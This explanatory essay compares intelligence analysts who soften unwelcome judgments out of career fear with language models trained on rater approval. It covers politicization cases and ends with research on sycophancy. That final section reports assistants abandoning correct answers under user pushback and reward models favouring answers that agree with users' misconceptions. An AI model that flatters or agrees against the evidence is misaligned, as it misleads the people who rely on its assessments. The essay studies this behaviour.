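# Career fear in intelligence analysts and approval-based training in AI briefers

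## What is career fear in intelligence analysis, and what is approval-based training?

Career fear in intelligence analysis is an analyst's expectation that they will lose a post, a promotion, a security clearance or access to the people who read their work if they deliver an unwelcome judgment. An unwelcome judgment is a conclusion that the evidence supports but the reader would rather not receive. Approval-based training is a method of developing language models in which a developer adjusts a model to give more of the answers that raters or users prefer.

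The two subjects are now connected because intelligence agencies give language models some of the analyst's work. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, announced that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against professional standards, but would not do their thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had already used AI to produce a whole report without human involvement, perhaps the first by any intelligence service, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). A language model that summarises or assesses information for a decision-maker is an AI briefer. Its training may have favoured answers that people liked, so it may not deliver bad news more freely than a person would, even though it has no post, clearance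 or promotion to lose.

### Analysts, estimates and briefers

Intelligence services collect information by intercepting calls, recruiting sources and photographing missile sites. Analysts combine this information with what the service already knows, and explain to an official what is happening and what will probably happen next. *AI and Expertise*, Martin's article in the CIA's own journal, says decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making because no policymaker can sit in on another government's deliberations. This delegation also makes it hard for the official to notice softening, which means weakening, hedging, delaying or leaving out an unwelcome judgment. For example, a president who reads that a foreign army is "under strain" usually hasn't seen the reports that could have supported "close to collapse".

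In the United States, *Analytic Standards* (2015) governs how analysts in every intelligence agency write. It is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The directive defines a judgment as a conclusion based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions, and it requires analysts to keep their judgments visibly separate from the underlying reporting. It also ties words to probabilities. "Likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. Deleting "very" from "very likely" therefore lowers a forecast from at least 80 percent to possibly as little as 55 percent. Analysts state their confidence in the evidence separately from the likelihood of the event, so they can hedge there too. In principle, the directive forbids letting a preference for some policy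 influence a judgment, or avoiding a difficult judgment to lower the risk of being wrong.

The most authoritative American intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a written assessment of one security question on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, an archived explainer from about 2008, describes how one is produced. A senior official, a congressional committee chair or a military commander requests an estimate, or the National Intelligence Council, the body of senior analysts that produces estimates, starts one itself. The council writes terms of reference that set the questions, and an intelligence officer picks a lead drafter. Experts from the agencies comment on the draft, then agency representatives debate it in a joint session. The CIA's clandestine service checks the sources. Finally, a board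 of agency chiefs, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, approves the text for the president and other readers. The process took less than three weeks for the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons and seventeen months for the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme.

That describes the system at full strength. According to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, about 20 of the council's people had left or lost their positions by July 2026, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and the official in charge was on administrative leave.

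Most of what a president reads is shorter and quicker. The President's Daily Brief is a set of articles, often a single page each, on the most pressing matters. In *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, Root draws on 15 years as a CIA analyst and treats more than five rounds of edits on one article as ordinary. She writes that the analysis that reaches the president no longer belongs to its author but to the intelligence community. Petersen (2005) opens *Making the Analytic Review Process Work* with the same principle, that finished intelligence is "a corporate product, not a personal one", and calls rigorous review the best guarantee of its quality. Petersen blames bad review on how well reviewers do their work, not on the number of layers. Reviewers can catch an analyst who has slanted a piece, but they also have careers of their own, and a manager who expects superiors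 to dislike a piece can soften a sentence that its author was willing to defend.

A briefer then takes the product to its reader in person. The officer in the CIA's *A Day in the Life of a PDB Briefer*, who serves a cabinet secretary, arrives at work at 2:30 in the morning and has chosen the day's items by 4. From 5 o'clock, analysts come in to explain the pieces they wrote, since briefers are usually experts on only one or two regions of the world. At 8 he has about 15 minutes to deliver all of it, so much of the job is choosing what to leave out. After the meeting, he and the other briefers pool their readers' reactions to each item and send them to the offices that wrote and collected the material. Analysts need this feedback to know which questions the reader still has, but they also learn from it within hours whether a piece pleased a powerful person.

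### What an analyst can lose

The mildest loss is access. A leader irritated by an office's conclusions may stop asking for its work or take briefings from somebody else. An analyst can also be passed over for promotion, transferred or dismissed. The most serious loss is the security clearance, the government's permission to handle secrets, because without it an analyst cannot do the work for any agency or for most contractors.

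Curlee (2026) writes in *What They Want to Hear* that a phone call can end an officer's clearance, "and with it a livelihood". An officer who loses a clearance for reporting wrongdoing may appeal to an advisory panel, but the head of the agency can ignore the panel's finding. Curlee briefed the vice president and worked for the National Security Council under two presidents. She openly criticizes the second Trump administration, which says it is restoring objectivity, but her account of how the pressure spreads does not depend on that dispute. She argues that officers who watch colleagues lose their jobs over a conclusion need no order to stay silent, because the institution "has been taught".

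Scholars classify such behaviour as politicization, which means distorting intelligence analysis to fit a policy or a leader's preference, whether by order or by hint. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, follows a common division between top-down pressure, where the leader's wishes distort the analysis, and bottom-up shading, where intelligence officers distort it voluntarily. He cites the textbook writer Mark Lowenthal, who says officers do the latter to curry favour or advance their careers. Self-censorship, in which analysts soften their analysis unasked because they expect a bad reception, does not fit neatly into either category, because they act voluntarily but in response to the leader's expected displeasure.

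He cautions that nobody knows how common bottom-up shading is, since few professionals will admit to it. He also cautions that an analyst may slant a report out of personal conviction about policy, which is politicization without career fear. Both points matter for any attempt to measure career fear.

Suppose a government has promised its public that an allied army's summer offensive will succeed. An analyst has reports of heavy losses, failing supply and no ground gained in a month. She first writes, "The offensive will very likely fail to reach its objectives before winter." Then she remembers how the minister received the last pessimistic paper and what happened to its author. Before sending the draft up, she changes the sentence to "The offensive faces challenges, and its outcome remains uncertain." Nobody asked for the change, and the new sentence isn't false, but this is still self-censorship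 because her evidence supported the stronger statement. The second wording would have been honest if the reports had really conflicted.

American agencies give analysts some protection. An analyst who suspects politicization can go to an ombudsman, who must keep complaints confidential so that analysts can speak up without fear of reprisal. Under the ODNI directive, analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures will not preserve confidentiality. Curlee objects that the ombudsman reports up the same chain of command that may be applying the pressure. The directive also requires analysts to describe plausible alternatives to a judgment, and agencies can record dissent in a footnote, but neither measure helps much when an analyst never writes the judgment down.

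### How a developer makes an assistant

A language model is a very large mathematical function that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, a computer goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever manner the opening suggests. Given a question, it may write an answer, a list of further questions, or a passage in the style of an internet forum. The later stages that turn a base model into an assistant are called post-training.

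Developers usually begin post-training with example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training the base model further on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. This training still makes the observed text more probable, but the text now consists of good replies to requests, so the model learns to respond like an assistant.

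Writing ideal answers is slow, and comparing two answers is much easier, so the next stage collects comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater (a person or another model) marks the better one. Raters normally work from guidelines that put accuracy and helpfulness first. But the record often includes only the choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater preferred an answer because it was correct or because it was agreeable.

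Training requires more judgments than any company could hire people to make, so developers use the raters' comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the model until it scores the answers raters chose higher than the ones they passed over. The model can then estimate how a rater would have scored answers that no rater has read.

Reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the assistant drifts towards whatever earns a high score. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the raters' choices, and most now combine several sources of reward. OpenAI lists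 correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answers, and says that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting model. The weight given to approval can therefore vary from one model to the next, and outsiders seldom know it.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can bring ordinary users' approval into this process at two points. A developer can turn the clicks into a reward signal during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this for an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. Clicks can also help decide which version the public receives, even if they played no part in training it. Before a release, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small share of users and compares, among other things, their thumbs ratings and their preferences between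 side-by-side answers.

A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use, so a minister who scowls at an AI briefer's summary does not change the model. His reaction can affect a later version only if somebody records it and uses it in one of these stages. But the model receives what he types immediately, and its training determines how it responds to hints about his wishes.

Sycophancy in an assistant means agreeing with a user when the evidence calls for correction or qualification. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, to include replies that fuel a user's anger or urge impulsive actions, but the narrower sense is more useful for briefers. In the example of the offensive, the minister might give an AI briefer the same reports and say, "Summarise these for me. I think we're finally breaking through." A sycophantic summary would open by confirming that the offensive is gaining momentum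 and mention supply problems near the end. If the reports did show a breakthrough, the same opening would be accurate.

### Functional counterparts

The analyst and the AI briefer both misled the same minister about the same offensive. The analyst did so because she foresaw that candour would harm her career. The model's training may have rewarded agreement, which could explain its behaviour without requiring it to foresee or dread anything. To examine whether the resemblance extends beyond this one invented example, we need a definition that does not depend on feelings. Two incentives are functional counterparts if they produce the same distortion under the same conditions.

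Softening here means weakening a conclusion that the evidence supports when the author has some sign that the reader would prefer a different one. Leaving fear out of the definition avoids a dispute about whether machines have inner lives, and it also suits human analysts. An analyst twenty years into the job may soften out of habit, without feeling afraid, and the minister is just as misinformed as if fear had been the cause.

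A counterpart in this sense has to match in direction, strength and visibility. Direction is whose wishes the text bends towards. An analyst usually knows which leader holds power over her career, whereas an assistant's raters may never have met the minister and may not share his politics. Strength is how often and how far the text softens a judgment when the evidence stays the same. Changing "very likely" to "likely" is a smaller fault than silence. Visibility is the chance that someone other than the author will notice the softening, from the drafts, from dissenting footnotes, or by asking a model the same question twice with a different opinion attached. Two pressures could have the same direction and still differ so much in strength or visibility that a safeguard against one would be useless against the other.

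Removing an incentive can also test whether it causes the softening. If career fear leads analysts to soften their assessments, analysts with secure careers should do so less. If training on approval makes a model sycophantic, a model trained without it should be less sycophantic. Any softening that remains must have another source, such as an analyst's wish to keep a leader's trust or habits of politeness in the text a model learned from. Replacing a human briefer with an AI briefer is not by itself such a test, because it removes career fear but may introduce approval-based training.

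## How did career fear change what analysts told leaders?

Career fear has more often made analysts change an emphasis, a degree of likelihood or a choice of subject, and has seldom made them write the opposite of what they believed. These changes have passed for professional caution. In *The Perils of Politicization*, a 2010 handbook chapter, Paul Pillar explains how a leader's wishes can affect what analysts write without anyone giving an order. He spent 28 years at the CIA and ended as the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia.

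Pillar thinks arm-twisting accounts for only a small part of politicization. An open demand to change a conclusion breaks the rules so plainly that analysts get angry and resist, knowing that any fair observer would side with them. But analysts rarely need a demand to know what officials want. They listen to discussions inside government, see how officials received earlier papers, and hear the same public speeches as everyone else. They also know that displeasing an official can bring a biting remark, a reputation for not being a team player, exclusion from meetings, or the loss of their job. Senior officers feel this most because they face policymakers in person, and their caution spreads to the offices they run.

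### From a leader's preference to the printed page

The choice of question can skew intelligence before analysts write anything. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration repeatedly asked the agencies to look for links between the Iraqi government and al-Qaida. Analysts could answer each request scrupulously and still give a misleading picture overall, because a thick file on possible links makes the links seem real. Pillar adds that officials easily forget that their own interest produced the file.

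Analysts also choose which papers to attempt. An intelligence service can study only a small fraction of the questions that deserve attention, so an analyst who expects officials to attack or ignore a paper can work on something else without breaking any rule. Tompkins (2025), in *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, points out that nobody will ever know about the analysis that people chose not to draft or approve for political reasons. Whole institutions can avoid a subject too. A writer in Responsible Statecraft (2020) noted that the agencies were reluctant to testify in open session that year about their annual survey of worldwide threats, and took their reluctance as a sign that President Trump's campaign of intimidation was working.

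An analyst who does write the paper has a lot of room in the wording. Pillar compares an intelligence judgment to a sliding lever, since most questions are about matters of degree, such as how strong an army is or how fast it is growing, and a slight influence can shift the answer a little. Presentation leaves even more room. Suppose a ceasefire covers six districts and has broken down in three. "The ceasefire is holding, except in the three border districts" and "The ceasefire has broken down, except in the three inland districts" describe the same facts but would leave a minister with opposite impressions. The order of the paragraphs has a similar effect, and analysts argue at length over which judgment should come first. Pillar thinks presentation is especially open to politicization because the official is satisfied and the analysts can tell themselves that they did not change their judgment.

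Managers ask tougher questions about drafts they expect an official to attack, demand more proof for them and send them back more often than drafts they expect to please. Each request can be reasonable, but managers create a bias by making such requests mainly of unwelcome papers. Analysts learn from this which papers are worth the effort.

In 1962 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the mistake weakened CIA director John McCone's standing in the Kennedy White House. A few months later he received a pessimistic draft on Vietnam, where the administration wanted to show progress. McCone returned it with instructions to heed the more optimistic views of military and civilian policy officials, and the analysts revised it. After the situation in Vietnam had worsened for several more months, he apologised to them and promised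 not to do it again.

Often the evidence doesn't support any firm conclusion, so analysts have no strong unwelcome judgment to soften. In August 1964, for example, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. An agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". President Johnson's administration wanted to announce an attack, the analysts reported one, and later research suggests they were wrong. Pillar thinks a preference at the back of somebody's mind is enough to settle a case like this one.

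Pillar concludes that some politicization is inevitable but concedes that very little of it can ever be proven, because nobody can show what an agency would have written under a different government. Others with long experience are more positive. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, the agencies have kept policymakers' pressure out of their judgments since the system began, with only manageable exceptions. The two views conflict less than they seem to if those exceptions are open interventions, which Pillar also considers rare. They still conflict over small adjustments, which archives can't settle because the adjustments were never recorded.

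### Orders, signals, selective use and retaliation

Curlee, the vice president's former briefer, sorts politicization into four types. She starts from Joshua Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts*. Rovner argues that politicization usually begins outside the agencies, when a leader oversells a policy, stakes his credibility on it and then needs the intelligence to match what he has told the public.

In direct manipulation, a leader demands a different conclusion or appoints somebody who will deliver it. This type is the easiest to recognise because it leaves evidence. In indirect politicization, officials signal the answer they want without ordering it, by asking the same question repeatedly or giving only some analysts access. Curlee's example is the pressure in the 1970s, under Presidents Nixon and Ford, for harsher estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. She thinks this type is probably the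 hardest to prove, since analysts who give in to the pressure can say that the arguments persuaded them.

Officials who cherry-pick don't change the analysis itself. They quote the reports that help them, go around the analysts to get raw reporting, or declassify only what supports their case, as they did before the Iraq war. Retaliation means punishing the people who reached an unwelcome conclusion. Curlee says the second Trump administration pioneered the use of security clearances for this purpose.

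Career fear plays a different part in each type. An analyst given a direct order knows whom a refusal will offend, while one given only hints has to guess, and acting on that guess is self-censorship. Cherry-picking requires no cooperation from analysts, so an agency's work could be misused even if none of its analysts were afraid. Retaliation comes too late to change the paper that provoked it, but it affects what other analysts write next.

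*On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015) summarizes a milder possibility from Mark Lowenthal's categories. After officials react badly to several conclusions, analysts may alter their later reports to avoid more bad reactions, even if nobody loses a job.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam, 1967

In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam and the CIA disagreed about the size of the enemy force. Public support for the war was falling, so the Johnson administration and the command were anxious to show progress, and a higher count would have suggested they had made little. General William Westmoreland, who led the command, wanted the lower number, while Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, argued for a higher one.

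Much of the dispute was over whether the count of Communist forces should include certain militias as well as regular soldiers, as CIA officers thought it should. In *Oral History Transcript*, an interview for the Lyndon B. Johnson Library, Adams (1984) says the serious trouble began after General Phillip Davidson took over the command's intelligence staff from General McChristian. Adams adds that Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the section that counted enemy soldiers and political cadres, remembered his difficulties starting at the same time. This fits Curlee's description of direct manipulation, which can work through appointments as well as orders. But Adams was a party to the dispute, and he is the source for Hawkins's recollection.

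The two sides settled the dispute by changing a definition. The final estimate left the disputed militias out of total Communist strength, which kept the headline number below the figure that the command was determined not to exceed. Readers had to look in the footnotes and back pages to find the militias. The CIA's chief negotiator described this as squaring the circle, since nobody had to write down a number he thought false. A count without militias can be honest if the omission is explained on the first page, but the people who chose this definition knew that the total had to stay below the command's limit.

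So the military's counters and the CIA's analysts and negotiators all knew about the militias. It is less clear how much President Johnson knew. The CIA's own history of its role in Vietnam policy credits Richard Helms, then its director, with passing Johnson some remarkably frank reports from his officers in 1967 and 1968. The agency may have been more candid in private than in a document it knew would be widely quoted.

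The evidence of career fear is weaker than the fame of this case might suggest. Pillar and Curlee describe pressure on the agency, but neither reports a threat to any particular analyst's job. The military staff who did the counting had more to lose, since they worked for the general who wanted the lower number. Adams, who did not work for him, kept objecting.

In January 1968 Communist forces launched the Tet Offensive, a series of attacks across South Vietnam. In Curlee's view, the scale of the attacks exposed the missing numbers. Adams charged in *Harper's* magazine in 1975 that American intelligence had deliberately understated the enemy's strength. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that a trial in late 1984 and early 1985 brought out a huge amount of further information. As a result, this dispute has a record that most others lack.

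### A slide in Baghdad, 2005

Curlee was a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005 and had spent the previous night in a bunker. By her account, a general told her to get out of her seat, sat down at her laptop and began deleting parts of her slide. He changed its assessment from "minimal progress" to progress and removed a graph of rising attacks. He told her he would be speaking to the president in an hour and that she should print the slide, and she did.

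The general and the analyst both knew what the original slide had shown. Curlee does not say what the general told the president, so the only certain change is the one on the slide. Even so, the example shows that a small edit can reverse a slide's message. The general added no false statement; he deleted an adjective and a picture. Anyone who saw only the printed version would have had no reason to suspect there had been another.

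He made no threat either, and as a four-star general he hardly needed to. Curlee writes that she "rolled over". She doesn't claim to have weighed her promotion prospects in those few seconds, and obedience to rank in a war zone would explain her behaviour as well as career fear would. But she presents the episode as an example of the pressure analysts face from superiors, and says those who speak up know that they alone may suffer the consequences. The general's edit was direct manipulation, and Curlee contributed by doing the printing and staying silent afterwards.

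The story is limited as evidence because it comes from one witness, who published it more than twenty years later and doesn't name the general. But it is an admission against her own interest, which is some reason to believe it. Pillar observes that intelligence officers are reluctant to describe their own part in politicization because it sounds like confessing a lack of integrity.

### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua, 2025

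The 2025 case has the best documented sequence of events. Days after the second Trump administration took office, Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, asked the National Intelligence Council whether the Venezuelan government had directed Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal gang, to invade the United States. Curlee, then a senior official on the National Security Council, passed on the question. She noticed that it matched, nearly word for word, the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the government had last used to intern foreign nationals during the Second World War. Anyone who knew the law could tell that the White House needed the answer to be yes.

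But in February the council judged that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, an essay by a former manager of CIA analysts. In late March somebody leaked the assessment to the press. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, called the leak a politicization of intelligence and said her office fully supported the administration's position. Her chief of staff, Joe Kent, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. In an email he told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.

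In early April, the council finished a revised version that used softer language but kept the original judgment. The government released it in early May in response to a freedom of information request, and within days Gabbard dismissed the acting chair and his deputy.

Curlee writes that the acting chair "held firm", while an article in Just Security says the council softened the language. Both can be right, because the council changed its tone but kept its conclusion. Readers of the April version could still learn that the White House's legal argument lacked support from its own intelligence agencies. The council softened the language after a written instruction, so this was not self-censorship. Kent gave a political reason for the change and did not say that a source was unreliable or that the council had misread the evidence.

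The case is therefore better evidence of what an unwelcome judgment can do to an analyst's career than of whether career fear changes analysts' conclusions. The acting chair did not change his conclusion to save his job. Any effect on other analysts would appear only in later papers, and outsiders cannot compare those with what the same analysts would have written had he stayed. But Gabbard did move the council from CIA headquarters to her own office's building, and a new group now reportedly examines sensitive assessments before the other agencies see them.

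### What officials told RAND

These three cases became known because somebody objected, confessed or leaked. To learn what happens when nobody does, researchers have to ask the officials themselves. Dictus, Shokh and colleagues did this in *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?* (2024), a Pentagon-sponsored study for RAND, a research organisation. They reviewed the published literature and conducted interviews. Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024) counts eleven interviewees, all former intelligence officials, while a reporter for The Intercept describes nearly a dozen current and former officials and policymakers, some of them anonymous.

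Dictus and colleagues found that policymakers and intelligence agencies introduce bias in different ways. Policymakers most often do it to minimise the appearance of dissent, while agencies tend to censor themselves. The researchers attribute this to incentives, because agencies want positive feedback from the officials they serve, and negative feedback brings few benefits to an officer's career or an agency's budget. This explanation is broader than career fear, since an agency that wants to stay relevant may soften its reports even if nobody in it expects to lose a job.

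One former official told the researchers that the "culture of fear was real" and that the agencies grow tired of bullying and withdraw. Another described work on foreign interference in elections during the first Trump administration. When the agencies were about to report that Russia had done something, policymakers would insist on adding language about another country, such as Iran, though the statement about Russia stayed in. The researchers also observed that analysts tried to avoid accusations of belonging to a "deep state", an alleged network of officials working against the president.

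The study also gives examples from the Obama years. John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, has written that superiors told analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy. He also described "politicization by omission", in which analysts left subjects out of regular updates because the results might displease their superiors. These examples make it harder to treat self-censorship as a response to one unusual president, although Dictus and colleagues found that perceptions of bias depend heavily on which administration is in power.

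Eleven interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The people who agreed to talk may have had stronger grievances than those who didn't, and they were describing their own profession from memory. The reviewer in Verdict, a lawyer who has represented Guantanamo detainees and declares his own bias on the subject, calls the study an adequate primer. He thinks the interviews add nothing to what earlier writers had established, and he complains that the study explains how bias arises when the Pentagon had apparently asked whether trust had declined over time. That complaint matters less here, since the interviews do support the account of how softening happens. They agree with Pillar, who was writing fourteen years earlier, but the study's literature review included him, so the agreement is not fully independent.

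### Dismissals and revocations, 2025 and 2026

Most of the officials whom RAND interviewed had worked under leaders who complained, shut people out and occasionally removed them. The second Trump administration has punished far more people, and more publicly. On his first day the president revoked the security clearances of 51 former officers who had spoken about Russian interference in elections. In August 2025 Gabbard publicly revoked 37 more, including a respected Russia specialist's. Curlee reports that the administration also dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over damage assessments that contradicted the president. The administration referred John Brennan, a former CIA director, for criminal investigation over the agencies' 2016 finding that Russia had interfered in that year's election to help Trump.

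Several of these people had already left government and no longer wrote reports, so losing a clearance could not lead them to soften one. Serving analysts could still conclude that they might be punished years after doing the work, under a different president from the one who had asked for it. Curlee also lists the firing of 100 transgender intelligence officers. No assessment prompted those firings, so analysts can learn from them that their jobs are insecure, but not which conclusions are dangerous.

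Some pressure came through public statements instead of dismissals. In March 2025 the agencies assessed that Iran was not currently trying to build a nuclear weapon. In June the president rejected this, and Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, then said that people had taken the assessment out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months". Both statements could be true, since one concerned Iran's decisions and the other its capacity. But analysts could see their own director shift the emphasis to capacity, which suited the president.

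Curlee connects this treatment of analysts to the war with Iran that followed in 2026. She argues that, with analysis "shut out, punished, or ignored", the White House seemed surprised that Iran was willing to close the Strait of Hormuz and that its government survived the supreme leader's death. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests instead that the president followed his instinct and relied on a small circle that did not include intelligence officials. If so, braver analysts would have changed little, and the war is poor evidence of the effects of career fear. Knowing what warnings the analysts wrote, and whether they softened any, would make it easier to choose between these explanations.

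In July 2026 the dispute reached the raw reports that analysts work from. On 16 July the president alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House declassified a mass of reports to support him. The agencies had judged, in a coordinated assessment, that Beijing "did not intend to try to affect the election". Officials thus used unevaluated reports to overrule a finished assessment, which is cherry-picking in Curlee's terms. She expects officers who recruit and run sources to start asking which of their reports are safe to send, but she offers no case of it yet.

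### The administration's reply

The administration says it is removing politics from intelligence. Gabbard's office said the dismissals at the council were necessary "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community", and her deputy chief of staff called the two officials "Biden holdovers" and accused them of politicizing intelligence themselves. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said in April 2025 that he was restructuring his agency to eliminate politicization by "bad actors in the past".

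Ratcliffe had made this kind of complaint before. In January 2021, as Director of National Intelligence at the end of Trump's first term, he accused analysts of playing down China's role in the 2020 election, according to The Washington Times (2021). Rubin (2026), in *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran*, similarly accuses the National Intelligence Council of "blatant politics" after a leak of one of its reports, and suggests that Trump should abolish it if nobody can find the leaker. The underlying worry is reasonable, because analysts have political opinions and leaks of their work harm a president's policy. Pillar accepts that some analysts slant their work to suit their own views. He thinks this is rarer than slanting it to suit a leader, because objectivity is central to how analysts see themselves and a single analyst's opinion can't affect anyone else's career.

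The administration's best case is its review of the 2016 assessment of Russian interference. Curlee, a critic of the administration, accepts that Ratcliffe's review found real problems. The authors had worked on a compressed schedule, too few people had seen the evidence, and the final version included a dossier of unverified allegations about Trump over the objections of senior analysts. But a bipartisan Senate committee had examined the assessment and upheld it, and its principal author, now retired, told reporters that nobody above him had interfered with its findings on Russia. The review could justify better procedures for the next assessment, but it is harder to see how it justified a criminal referral.

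The Tren de Aragua dismissals do not fit well with the claim that the officials were biased. If the assessment had been biased, Gabbard's office could have identified the error when the council revised it. The recorded instruction was about the trouble the text might cause her and the president, and the revised version reached the same judgment. The administration could still argue that it removed the officials for the leak, but the reasons her office gave publicly were their politics and alleged bias, and it gave no example of either.

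It is hard to judge whether the CIA was right to retract or revise 19 reports. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, in The Contrarian, reports that a presidential advisory board drawn from outside the agencies flagged them after reviewing hundreds of CIA products, and that Ratcliffe ordered their withdrawal or revision to remove bias. The subjects included white-nationalist terrorism, violence against gay and transgender people, and women's reproductive health. The CIA published redacted versions of three of the reports, and several former officials who read them questioned the agency's reasons. Nobody outside government can check the other sixteen. An agency may properly withdraw weak work, but this list leans towards subjects the administration dislikes, and a general search for bias would presumably have found some on other subjects.

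The rules the White House claims to be restoring also apply to the declassified assessments it released in July 2026. One was a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat Trump. Curlee points out that it had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources, and used none of the standard language for expressing likelihood. A more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all of these. The document that most helped the president therefore met the fewest of the standards. There are also signs of a political test for appointments. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *An attack on US intelligence*, interviewers have asked senior professionals about their political preferences before giving them posts that are supposed to be apolitical.

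An accusation of bias threatens an analyst's career whether or not it is true. Analysts can face professional consequences for breaking the written standards, as a former practitioner notes in the Cobb County Courier's *Why Americans need well-informed national security decisions*, so a leader can punish an unwelcome judgment by calling it biased. Tompkins, who takes no side on any of the 2025 disputes, suggests in a professional journal that his colleagues can respond by replacing an unwelcome conclusion with a list of signs for the reader to watch for. A conditional paper, he argues, may be "palatable enough to survive publication". He offers this as a way to get the evidence to someone who would reject the conclusion, and it may sometimes do that. But where the evidence already supports the conclusion, leaving it out still softens the analysis.

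## How does rewarding approval teach a model to agree?

A language model can become agreeable if raters choose agreeing answers a little too often and training makes whatever they chose more common.

### Evidence that raters reward agreement

In a 2021 blog post, Ajeya Cotra worried that training on human judgments would produce answers that appeal to the judges but are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this idea on real training data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and later writers who blame raters' preferences for sycophancy usually cite their results.

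Researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced by newer models. The assistants praised an argument more warmly when the user claimed to like it. They often dropped a correct answer when the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the user suggested a wrong answer, even while admitting uncertainty, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent.

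All five AI assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 traits, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a statistical model to predict from those labels which answer the person had chosen. It predicted correctly on about 71 percent of pairs not used to fit it. With the other traits held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. But no single trait changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

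Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 assistant scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer highest 45 percent of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

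These raters did not hold the misconceptions they were judging and could not look anything up, so some of their errors came from being unable to tell a convincing answer from a correct one, rather than from enjoying flattery. The test was also hard, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

The reward model's effect on a model's behaviour was less clear. In one test, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but credited it to the wrong poet. Repeating the user's mistake became rarer when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, but more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. A bias among raters could evidently make this behaviour more or less common, and Sharma and colleagues left the reason to later work.

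### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training an assistant against a reward model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer an account of when this training pushes an assistant towards agreement. They trace the bias from raters' choices to the reward model's scores, and from those scores to the assistant's behaviour.

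The first step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often a rater picks one answer over the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88 percent. To train a reward model, a developer looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

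The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the difference in scores from raters' choices. If raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62 percent of the time, the odds are 62 to 38, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry pattern, the average log-odds in favour of agreement equals agreeing answers' average lead in score, which they call the reward gap.

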